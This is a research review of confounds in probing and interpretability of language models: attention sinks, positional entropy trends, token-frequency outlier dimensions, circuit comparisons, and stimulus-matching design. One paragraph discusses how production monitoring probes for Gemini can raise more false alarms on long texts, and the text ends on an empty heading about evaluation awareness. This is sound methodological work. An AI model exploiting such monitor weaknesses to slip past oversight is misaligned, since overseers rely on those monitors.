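The usual sink score also depends on length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues average the weight on the first token over all tokens of a text and count a head as a sink if the average reaches 0.3. The first token always contributes a weight of 1, and under uniform attention the second contributes 0.5, the third 0.33, and so on. A head with uniform attention would therefore count as a sink in any text of up to nine tokens. This hardly matters for their mathematics problems, but it could for a dataset of very short prompts. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) avoids the problem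 by averaging only from the seventeenth token on.

Yang and Song also found that the sink can first form at different layers for different prompts. In Qwen3 it formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, although activation size jumped abruptly at layer 6 for both groups. In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, the sink formed at the same layer for every input. Where the layer varies, one prompt may already have a sink at a given layer while another does not, and a difference in their spectral entropy may reflect when the sink forms rather than what the prompts are about.

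### Whether dropping the first token is enough

The obvious remedy is to leave the first token out of the calculation, but it has to stay in the input. If a researcher deletes it from the prompt, the second token moves into first place and almost certainly develops massive activations too.

Leaving out the first token's vector may not be enough, because Sun and colleagues also found massive activations on some periods and newlines. In early layers, several heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, much as the first token can attend only to itself, and this triggers the same amplification. If one such period remains with a norm 100 times that of the other tokens, the cap of 0.29 bits for 200 tokens still applies, so dropping the first token achieves very little. Longer texts contain more periods and newlines, and code contains more newlines, so the number of these tokens may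 well differ between two classes of prompt.

Flagging tokens by norm seems safer than flagging them by position. The cutoff should be relative to the other tokens at the same layer, because absolute norms vary between models. In Gemma 7B, for example, all tokens start with large norms, and the first token later stands out because its norm stays large while the others shrink. A direct test would compute spectral entropy with all tokens, without the first token, and without any flagged token. If the last two results agree, dropping the first token is enough for that model and dataset.

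Attention entropy depends heavily on whether the first token is included. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token, which acts as an attention sink, and spreads the rest evenly over 99 others. Its entropy is 0.78 nats, which looks like concentrated attention. If the researcher drops the first token and rescales the other weights to sum to one, the entropy rises to 4.60 nats, the maximum for 99 tokens. A paper needs to state which entropy it uses, because the first reflects how strongly the head relies on the sink and the second reflects how it treats the rest of the text.

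Excluding the first token from the analysis does not remove the attention sink's effect on other tokens. A head that attends mainly to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, adds little to the current token's hidden state, and this also affects later hidden states.

### Entropy along a text

Next-token entropy falls as a text goes on, because earlier text helps predict later text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured how far into a text this fall continues. They ran 30,000 web documents through each of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the surprisal at each position. They used 4,096 tokens per document for three of the models and 2,048 for the fourth, which they trained themselves.

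Average surprisal was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Every document filled the whole window, so a changing mix of texts cannot explain the curve. In three models, average next-token entropy closely matched average surprisal at long contexts. In Qwen3 8B, entropy was lower than surprisal, which means the model was overconfident.

About half of the decline in entropy at later positions comes from a growing share of almost perfectly predictable tokens, and the rest comes from a slow fall in the entropy of the other tokens. Subtracting the average entropy at each position would therefore not make positions fully comparable. Late positions would still have a larger share of tokens whose entropy was near zero before the subtraction, so a detector with a fixed threshold would still behave differently there.

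Surprisal also depends on genre. With the same model, it was higher for poems than for web text or Wikipedia, and it appeared to level off in poems while it kept falling in the other two. A correction fitted on web pages would therefore subtract too much from the late tokens of a poem.

Much of this position effect comes from the language itself. Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters in the text, without using a model, and found weak statistical dependence across thousands of characters. The model's greater certainty late in a text is therefore partly justified. Removing the position effect makes sense when comparing the difficulty of two words at different positions, but not when measuring how certain the model is.

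The entropy of hidden states changes in the opposite direction. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B on 262,144 texts at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. For each layer and position, they trained a small network to encode a hidden state as a string of bits and reconstruct the state from it. The training penalizes bits that vary unnecessarily or vary together, so the entropy of the bits estimates how much information the set of hidden states contains. The estimates were accurate on artificial data with a known entropy.

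This entropy rose with position and then leveled off, at later positions in deeper layers. Unlike the spectral entropy discussed above, it is calculated across many texts at one position instead of many tokens within one text. Some of the initial rise is unavoidable, because a hidden state can reflect only one token at position 1 but any of a vast number of eight-token sequences at position 8. The leveling-off is more informative, and Cho and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how much context each layer can hold. However, each point comes from a separately trained network, so differences in how well the networks fit could affect the shape of the curve.

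In a second experiment, entropy instead fell as prompts got longer. The prompts gave some solved examples and then asked for the sentiment of a film review, and the researchers read the hidden state at the final colon. Adding examples also lengthened the prompt, so this design cannot cleanly separate the two effects. But length alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since entropy rises with length in ordinary text. The examples probably narrow down the task, which makes the final hidden states more alike. A length correction fitted on ordinary text would have the wrong sign here.

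Attention entropy also varies by layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues average it over all tokens and find that it is 0.7 to 0.75 in the first few layers, then drops abruptly to 0.3 to 0.4 when the massive activations appear. It rises again in the last layers only in models without rotary position encoding. Models with that encoding instead develop heads that focus on the current or previous token.

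In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) show how much of the curve comes from training. They trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, with the tokens in forward, reversed or scrambled order, and divided attention entropy by its maximum at each position. Before training, entropy was close to the maximum, as expected from a random network's near-uniform attention. After training, the forward and backward models had similar curves, while the models trained on scrambled text had much higher entropy, especially in early and middle layers. All the models trained on the same tokens in sequences of the same length, so neither length nor token frequency can explain the difference.

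They also ranked the attention weights by the distance between the two tokens and found a preference for both the nearest and the farthest tokens. The preference for the farthest tokens is hard to separate from an attention sink. In a window of 1,024 tokens, only the first token can be 1,023 tokens before another, and very large distances always involve tokens near the start. Averaging by distance therefore mixes a preference for remote tokens with a preference for the first token.

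### Counts that models use

Some predictions require position and length, so these variables are not always a nuisance. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The input contains only tokens, so the model has to compute how many characters have passed since the last line break, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits.

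The counting starts in the first layer. Several heads attend to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spread their attention over recent tokens. The attention left on the line break indicates how many tokens have passed. The heads' output converts this to characters at about four per token, correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Together, five first-layer heads explain 93% of the variance in the character count (*R*² = 0.93), and 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97%. Later heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and the model then combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

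A linear probe recovered the character count with an *R*² of 0.985, but the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Removing only the single direction that the probe finds would therefore leave much of the information about the count in the hidden states.

Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace that contains it, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They compared this with deleting a random subspace of the same size. In one prompt, they replaced the average activation for the true count, 42 characters, with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model predicted a line break.

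Inserting the string "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the count by drawing the attention of some of the counting heads away from the last line break. In files that list changes to code, "@@" marks positions. Of 180 two-character strings, most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, but a few, mainly from code, disrupted the prediction badly.

This count restarts with every line, so two sets of prompts matched on total length can still differ in it. Emails with fixed line widths and unwrapped web text could differ in these dimensions at the same token position. Removing the count would eliminate a nuisance variable in a study of sentiment, but a study of formatting would lose the mechanism it is meant to measure.

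Models also carry information about the length of their own answers. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models to shorten sentences and trained a small neural network to predict how many tokens the model had generated so far. Using the attention output of Llama-2-7B's second layer, the network reached an *R*² of 0.95 to 0.99, depending on the prompt. This is unsurprising, since causal attention already makes position available.

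Their scaling experiment is better evidence that the model uses this information. In Llama-2-13B, they multiplied the most predictive entries of that attention output by positive or negative factors during generation. When the prompt specified lengths in detail, negative factors made summaries longer and positive factors made them shorter, while scaling the least predictive entries made little difference. When the prompt gave no length, positive factors did not shorten the summaries, so these entries do not control length in general.

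Remaining length is harder to explain by arithmetic because the model has not yet generated the remaining tokens. *How Much is Left?* trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using seven datasets. At the last prompt token, the probe predicted total answer length better than the dataset's median length did in every case. On the natural-language datasets, the probe's average error was 57% to 88% of the median's. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics, the error was 42.3 tokens for the probe and 58.7 for the median.

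Surface features of the prompt explain only part of the probe's improvement over the median. A regression on prompt-length features alone had an error of 52.4 tokens, achieving 38% of that improvement, and adding word statistics raised the share to half. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe that predicts mistakes at the last prompt token can therefore succeed by detecting the expected answer length, even if the prompts are matched for length.

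Hidden states during the answer usually improve the estimate. A probe applied at every answer token was better than a countdown from the first estimate by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, but fell by 0.7 at other tokens at similar positions. Because the comparison tokens were different words, the probe may simply respond to "Wait" itself.

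Adding the probe's direction to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. This is weaker causal evidence than in the line-break study, because the researchers did not test random directions of the same size. They also discarded answers that reached the 1,024-token limit. For Llama, this removed less than 0.5% of the grade-school answers but 31% to 37.5% of the answers in a dataset of long reasoning problems, so the results on that dataset apply only to problems with comparatively short answers.

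### Probes at different positions and lengths

A probe's classifications can become less stable during generation even if it decodes hidden states equally well. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models to detect spam and classify the sentiment of film reviews. The probes used hidden states from either the last prompt token or the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token. Across all probe types and positions, accuracy ranged from 74% to 87% for the reviews and from 91% to 99% for spam.

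Khatri then ran the same inputs with different batch sizes and numerical precisions, which changes the rounding inside the model. Only 0.076% of the verdicts changed at the last prompt token, but up to 2.8% changed during generation, mostly because the runs had produced different text. With one common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size caused 25% of the runs to diverge by the 20th token. Where the tokens still matched, 0.12% to 0.15% of the verdicts changed at each generated position, compared with 12.9% where the tokens had diverged. Without separating these cases, the increase during generation would have looked like an effect of position.

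Some information takes many tokens to develop. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six models sequences of 20,000 letters from artificial random processes. Each process moves between a few hidden conditions and emits a letter at every step. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each condition given the letters so far. The researchers trained linear probes to recover these probabilities from the models' hidden states.

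At positions beyond 15,000, the best probes reached an *R*² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. Probes fitted on the first 5,000 positions did worse in very early stretches of the sequence and recovered only a coarse version of the expected pattern there. The models' predictions were also poor at the start and improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. A researcher who tested only short prompts could have concluded that the models do not represent these probabilities. Ordinary English should need far less context because the models learned its patterns in training.

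The 15,000-token cutoff removes most of this learning effect. But training and test tokens still came from the same sequence, where neighboring hidden states resemble each other, so Balcells and colleagues also tested on separate blocks of positions and on new sequences. The results were similar except for some processes in one of the four families.

Pooling over all tokens includes the first token, which can dominate the mean. Suppose its norm is 1,000 in a middle layer and every other token has a norm of 1. The first token then contributes a vector of norm 50 to the mean over a 20-token text and one of norm 5 over 200 tokens, while all the other tokens together contribute at most 1. A probe on the mean could predict text length from the size of the first token's contribution, because that token's activation is nearly the same in every text. Using only the last token avoids this problem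 unless that token has massive activations itself. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token beat maximum pooling, which is consistent with such an effect but does not isolate it.

Monitoring probes often have to handle texts much longer than their training examples. Kramár and colleagues studied this problem in Google's models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Probes trained on short contexts had a test error of 2.53%. Training with long-context data reduced this to 2.38%, or about 6% fewer errors, but was 22 times as expensive. Such similar averages can still hide a difference in the kind of error, because the false-alarm rate of a maximum-pooled score rises with length even when the probe works equally well on every token. Reporting false alarms and misses separately for each range of lengths would reveal this difference.

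## Measured effects of token frequency

A researcher can fix position and length by giving every prompt the same number of tokens, but token frequency depends on which words the prompt uses. Frequency affects each token's input embedding, the later hidden states, and the next-token probabilities.

### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

Frequency distorted similarity scores before transformers existed. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, recount that Schnabel and colleagues found a frequency bias in 2015 in older models, which give each word a single fixed vector. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh measured the anisotropy of transformer layers, which he defined as the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. This average would be near zero if hidden states pointed in all directions equally often. In the last layer of GPT-2 it was close to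 1, as if all hidden states lay in a narrow cone. In later layers, two random words were almost as similar as two uses of the same word.

Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few dimensions produce the cone. The dot product in cosine similarity has one term per dimension, so they averaged each dimension's contribution over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, a 2019 model, one of the 768 dimensions accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, three dimensions accounted for 97%. A single dimension with a mean far from zero is enough to make unrelated hidden states look similar. If one dimension is 100 in every hidden state, and the other 767 are independent with mean zero and variance one, two unrelated hidden states have a cosine similarity of about 10,000/10,767, or 0.93.

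These dimensions vary a lot between tokens, so they largely determine which pairs look similar. If they were constant, they would only raise all similarities together. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimension from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones.

To correct for this, they standardized the word vectors, subtracting each dimension's mean over a corpus and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities between the vectors then agreed better with human similarity ratings in nearly every layer of four models. The last layers did about as well as the middle ones. Earlier researchers had concluded that the last layers lose word meaning, because similarities there barely matched human ratings without standardization. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions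 also have very high variance.

Standardization does not remove frequency information, however. An entry that correlates with log frequency has exactly the same correlation after standardization, so a linear probe can still use it. If the entry had low variance, standardization even increases its influence on cosine similarity, because every entry now has the same variance.

### Position or frequency?

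The dominant dimensions are outlier dimensions, which have extreme values for most tokens, unlike the massive activations of the previous section, which occur at only a few. *BERT Busters* (2021) found outlier dimensions in ten models and showed that they appear early in training. Six of the models belong to the family of BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced the outliers to position embeddings, the vectors that a model adds to tokens to mark their positions. In RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, dimension 588 held the largest entry of every hidden state they examined, and dimension 77 held the smallest entry in 88% of them. Both dimensions also stand out in RoBERTa's position embeddings. When the researchers trained RoBERTa from scratch without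 position embeddings, no outliers appeared. But that model had a perplexity of 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version, so it may lack outliers because it learned so little. Setting the outliers to zero in the original models made the hidden states nearly isotropic, which is stronger evidence that the outliers cause the cone.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) linked the same two RoBERTa dimensions, and two in BERT, to token frequency. They correlated the size of the entry in each dimension with how often the current token occurs in a corpus similar to the training text. The correlations were much higher for the outlier dimensions than for random ones. One of the BERT dimensions correlated most strongly with frequency in the middle layers, and the other did so in the early layers.

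Position and frequency overlap in BERT because every text starts with the same special marker, which is therefore extremely frequent. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the analysis without the special markers and found the same overall trend, so frequency seems to have its own effect. But frequency is very unlikely to be the only cause, since they also found an outlier dimension in an image transformer, which doesn't process words.

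Disabling both dimensions in BERT, by setting 48 of its 110 million parameters to zero, cut accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Disabling two random dimensions did not change accuracy.

Recent models that generate text have a different kind of outlier dimension. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia 12B they found 36 outliers among 5,120 dimensions, and these evidently push the model toward common words. Setting them to zero cut next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only the outliers, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 passages and used just 195 different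 tokens.

Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In OPT 13B and Gemma 9B, removing the outliers barely affected accuracy. Puccetti and colleagues found the reverse in BERT, which predicted common words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from BERT's design or from the two studies' different definitions of an outlier.

The two studies also measure the frequency of different tokens. Puccetti and colleagues used the token the model has just read, and Macocco and colleagues used the token it is about to predict. A hidden state at the end of a prompt can reflect both frequencies. Ending every prompt with the same colon keeps the last token's frequency constant. But the expected answer may still be a common word in one group of prompts and a rare name in the other, and a probe for correct answers could use that difference.

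### Token frequency neurons and entropy

Without context, a model can do no better than predict each token at its overall frequency. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that move a model's output toward or away from this frequency distribution. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count every token.

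They first defined a frequency direction for the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into next-token probabilities. Its entry for each vocabulary item *v* is the log of the item's overall probability *f*(*v*) minus the average of these logs. Adding *c* times this direction to the logits multiplies each next-token probability by *f*(*v*)^*c* and rescales them to sum to one. At *c* = 0.1, this about doubles the probability of a token relative to that of a token 1,000 times less common.

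The researchers then fixed one last-layer neuron at a time to its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They repeated this while holding the logits constant along the frequency direction. The change in loss stayed about the same for most neurons but shrank substantially for a few, so those few affect the loss largely through the frequency direction. Stolfo and colleagues called them token frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

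One of these neurons lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This moves the output closer to the overall token distribution because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron also raises next-token entropy.

An identity shows how frequency enters that entropy. For an output distribution *p*,

H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *f*(*v*) − D(*p* ‖ *f*)

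The first term is large when the model assigns high probability to rare tokens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *p* equals *f* and grows as the two distributions become more different. Entropy is therefore high when the model assigns high probability to rare tokens or when its output distribution is close to the overall one.

The identity holds for any reference distribution, so it does not prove that models use frequency. Stolfo and colleagues measured the divergence in the other direction, D(*f* ‖ *p*), and found a correlation of −0.63 with entropy. Some of that correlation is probably automatic, because a confident prediction is far from any broad distribution. The experiments that hold the frequency direction constant are better evidence that models use frequency.

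Prompts that lead up to surnames will usually have higher entropy than prompts that lead up to function words such as "of", even if the model handles both equally well. A researcher can use the first term of the identity to check for this, by computing the average log frequency of the expected tokens for each prompt and comparing the two sets. Token frequency affects surprisal too. If a model's output equals the overall token distribution, the surprisal of a token is minus its log frequency, which is one reason why researchers dispute whether surprisal and frequency have separate effects on reading times.

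### Token identity through the layers

A token's identity determines its frequency, so a probe that can identify individual tokens can also learn which ones are common. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer of several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to identify the current token from its hidden state. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the output.

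They also tested whether shared words distort similarity. Each test had a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that reused most of its words but changed the meaning. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Layers failed at every depth, most often in the middle, where the token was hardest to decode. Even models trained to compare meanings often failed when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a color, or a relation between objects.

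Choosing a middle layer does not prevent word-level effects. In BERT, for example, one outlier dimension tracks frequency most closely in layers 4 to 6 of 12. Even where probes identify tokens poorly, they may still recover token frequency, because it is a single number and a probe may need only one direction to read it.

The last layer also retains the words. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last-layer hidden states. At each position, they adjusted an input vector until the model reproduced the recorded hidden state, then looked for a real token near that vector. With their most thorough settings, they recovered 97.5% of the prompts exactly.

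Common words such as "the", "and" and "of" caused most of the failures. Słowikowski and Majewski say this is because the starting vectors of common function words lie so close together that a small error leads to the wrong word. This is plausible, but they report numbers of failures rather than failure rates, and common words have more opportunities to fail. Of 542 failures, 417 involved tokens that begin with a space, which is how GPT-2 marks the start of a word. Most tokens in English prose begin that way, so this share is hard to interpret without knowing the share among all the tokens tested.

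### Different circuits for rare and common words

A circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that can perform a task almost as well as the whole model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finding different circuits for rare and common words means that the model processes them differently. The experiments varied token frequency and kept the task the same.

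In the copying task, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. Every prompt had 21 tokens, so length and read position were constant. Four conditions each drew their words from a single frequency band, and a fifth sampled words in proportion to their frequency. The four bands had the same distribution of word lengths and contained only lowercase words.

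To find a circuit, an algorithm tests a model's connections one by one. It replaces each connection's activation with the activation from a corrupted prompt, which has random words in place of the five repeated words. If the model's output hardly changes, the algorithm drops the connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the algorithm three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

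In the four larger models, rare words produced somewhat larger circuits than common ones. Two circuits from the same frequency band also shared slightly more connections than two from different bands. Overlap in the table is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Benefit that transfers to other bands |
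|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The differences mean little, as the last column shows. The researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those that the algorithm found for only one condition. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition that the extra connections came from, and by 73 points on the others. Connections that seemed specific to rare words were almost as useful for common words. The overlap figures also show that the algorithm is unstable, since two runs on the same band in this model shared less than 40% of their connections.

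Swapping hidden states between prompts led to the same conclusion. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the last position with one from another prompt, the four larger models predicted the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

One result seems to contradict this. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute the gap to circuit size, because the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. A second task, choosing between "is" and "are", supports this explanation. Rare nouns did not consistently produce larger circuits in that task, and the gap reversed in four of the five models.

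A null result like this is convincing only if the method can detect real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. In six of these models, they confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21. A transfer test is needed to show that different circuits reflect different mechanisms, and in this one, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

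Frequency did have one clear effect in the copying task, where the model's prediction settled at later layers for rare words than for common ones. The researchers measured this by applying the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers. The prediction settled 61% to 72% of the way through the network for common words and 78% to 90% for rare words. In Pythia 1.4B the gap was about 29% of the depth, or seven of its 24 layers. A probe at a fixed layer may therefore find less information about rare words only because the model has not finished processing them. Because every word in a prompt came from the same frequency band, the delay could come from reading rare words or from predicting one.

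### How to measure frequency

The best measure of token frequency is how often each of the model's tokens appears in its training text. Bayat Makou and colleagues could count this for Pythia, using about 300 billion tokens. Macocco and colleagues used a Wikipedia corpus as a substitute, and Puccetti and colleagues combined Wikipedia with a collection of books.

A substitute corpus gives the least accurate frequencies for rare tokens. In a corpus of 100 million tokens, a token with a true rate of 0.05 per million should occur five times, but by chance it could easily occur three times or seven. Wikipedia also contains little code or conversation, so tokens common in them will look rarer than they were in training. These errors weaken any later control for frequency. If the substitute's log frequencies correlate at 0.9 with the true ones, a regression on the substitute leaves 19% of the variance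 in true log frequency uncontrolled.

Frequency counts should go on a log scale. On a raw scale, the step from 1 to 2 occurrences per million is as large as the step from 100 to 101, although the first doubles the model's exposure to the word and the second hardly changes it. The log scale also matches surprisal, which is a log probability. Bayat Makou and colleagues made their frequency bands equally wide on this scale, so the most common words in each band are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest.

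Words that the tokenizer splits are harder to handle because a rare word can consist of common tokens. A rare surname, for example, may be split into three very common pieces. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided the problem by using only single-token words, which works for an experiment but not for ordinary text. For ordinary text, it seems best to record the frequency of the whole word, the frequency of the token at the read position, and the number of pieces. The number of pieces matters because researchers often average the pieces' vectors into one. As with mean pooling, an average over more vectors varies less, so rare words can end up with systematically different vectors simply because more pieces were averaged.

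Pythia's tokenizer treats "the" with and without a leading space as two different tokens, so a word list that ignores spaces will give the wrong frequency for at least one of them.

Even when word frequency is counted perfectly, it correlates with other properties. Rare words tend to be longer, and they more often begin with a capital letter because many are names. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only lowercase words, their rarest band shrank from 935 words to 97, and they had to leave it out of the main comparison. They also excluded the most common 1% of words, which are mostly function words, so their conclusions do not cover words like "the" and "in", which the outlier dimensions favor most. Among the most common words, frequency is nearly impossible to separate from part of speech, because there are hardly any rare function words to compare with.

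Children usually learn common words first, so frequency also correlates with age of acquisition, the age at which people typically learn a word. This age cannot affect a language model directly, but words that children learn early also tend to be short, concrete and typical of simple texts, and a model can learn all of these properties from its training data.

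## Experiments with matched stimuli

Researchers who write or select their own prompts can prevent many of these correlations instead of correcting for them afterwards. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long designed their experiments this way. Most of their methods also work for language models, and some are much easier to use there.

### How psycholinguists build their materials

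The cleanest design puts the same target word in two contexts, as in "The fishermen reached the bank before noon" and "The customers reached the bank before noon". "Bank" is the fifth word of both sentences, so its length, frequency and position cannot explain a difference in reading time. But "customers" is more common than "fishermen", which may affect how people read what follows. An experiment therefore needs many such pairs, with the more common context word appearing in each condition about equally often.

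Some questions require different target words. To compare nouns with verbs, for example, a researcher selects two sets of words with the same distribution of length and frequency and places them at the same position in similar sentences. This position is usually before the end of the sentence, where readers tend to slow down.

People remember what they have read, so no participant should see the same item in two versions. Latin-square counterbalancing prevents this by dividing the versions among several lists, of which each participant reads only one. For 36 items in four versions, list 1 has items 1 to 9 in version A, 10 to 18 in B, 19 to 27 in C and 28 to 36 in D, and each further list shifts the versions by one. Each list then contains nine items in each version, and every item appears in every version across the four lists.

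Matched stimuli become harder to find as researchers discover more factors to control. Cutler (1981) asked in the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance* whether psycholinguists would still be able to run any experiments in 1990. If each control rules out half of the remaining candidates, six controls reduce 2,000 words to about 31.

### Where matching fails

Many researchers check their matching with a significance test and take a p-value above 0.05 as proof that the two sets are equal. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, counted how often this happened in the journal *Brain & Language* between 2011 and 2013. Of the 86 articles that reported known properties of their stimuli or participants, 58 applied significance tests to those properties, and 47 of those treated a non-significant result as evidence of matching.

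The test concerns the population that the words came from, but the experimenter needs to know about the words in the experiment, whose lengths and frequencies are already known. The test also cannot show whether a difference in length affects the outcome.

The test result also depends heavily on the number of items. With 20 prompts per group, a length difference of 0.57 standard deviations gives p = 0.08, so many researchers would call the groups matched. Yet by the earlier formula, length alone would separate them with an AUROC of 0.66. With 2,000 prompts per group, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations gives p = 0.03, although the AUROC is only 0.52. Sassenhagen and Alday also simulated studies with large true effects and found that such tests can lead researchers to reject at least half of them as confounded, even though they are usable.

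They recommend matching the stimuli reasonably well, describing the remaining difference without a p-value, including the nuisance factors in the final analysis, and using more items.

Matching can also leave an unrepresentative set of items. Suppose log frequency and word length correlate at −0.6. Words one standard deviation rarer than average are then typically 0.6 standard deviations longer, and words one standard deviation more common are typically 0.6 shorter. To match the two groups on length, a researcher has to pick rare words that are unusually short and common words that are unusually long. The result may not hold for ordinary rare and common words.

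Those unusual words can introduce a new confound. Short rare words such as "newt" and "sloop" often name concrete things, while long common words such as "government" and "information" are often abstract. Matching on length would then make concreteness correlate with frequency. Matching prompts on the combined length of prompt and answer also creates a confound, through the collider described earlier.

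Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues examine the common practice of splitting a continuous variable into "low" and "high" groups and matching the groups on other properties in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (2019). Splitting loses statistical power because it treats a word just above the cutoff like one far above it. In *Stimulus Selection As a Researcher Degree of Freedom* (2018), the same team used data on spoken-word recognition to show that this practice can also lead to wrong conclusions. A researcher can usually choose among many matched subsets, and the results may differ between them. With a language model, a researcher can easily draw 1,000 matched subsets at random and report the full range of results.

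Matching stimuli on inaccurate frequencies leaves part of the true difference in frequency in place, even though the measured frequencies look identical. The regression on a substitute corpus, described earlier, has the same problem.

### Full crossing and the sample of items

When a model processes each prompt separately, fatigue, practice and memory of earlier items can't affect the results, so researchers can run every item in every version instead of using a Latin square. They can also vary position within an item by placing filler text of different lengths before it, using the same fillers for all versions. For 36 items, four versions and ten fillers, this takes 1,440 short runs. Each needs to be run only once, because identical runs differ only by rounding.

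Because of the causal mask, the words that distinguish the two conditions have to come before the read position. Reading experiments with people don't have this requirement, since readers can look back at an ambiguous word after reading the rest of the sentence.

A fully crossed design does not make up for having few items. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized researchers for testing whether an effect would recur with new participants but not with new words. He called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy and thought almost everyone in the field made it.

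Suppose average reading times vary between words with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, and nouns and verbs do not differ overall. The means of 20 random nouns and 20 random verbs will still differ by chance, and this difference has a standard deviation of 30 × √(2/20), or 9.5 milliseconds. Adding participants measures the difference more precisely but does not reduce it, so with enough participants it becomes statistically significant. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated several standard tests and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate.

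The same thing can happen with a model. If a researcher runs each of 20 items per condition after 100 different fillers, each condition has 2,000 measurements but only 20 items. If measurements of the same item correlate at 0.5, treating all 2,000 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + 99 × 0.5), or 7.1, and raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 78%. Averaging the measurements for each item before testing avoids this, as do the mixed-effects models in the next section.

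If both conditions use the same items, the researcher can calculate one difference per item, which cancels out the item's own level, and test whether these differences are reliably above or below zero. *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) raises the possibility that only some items in a counterbalanced design show the effect. A plot of the differences would show this pattern, which an average would hide.

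Clark's argument applies to models as well as words. A single trained model is like a single participant, so an effect in one model may not occur in others, no matter how many prompts the researcher uses.

### Testing for evaluation awareness

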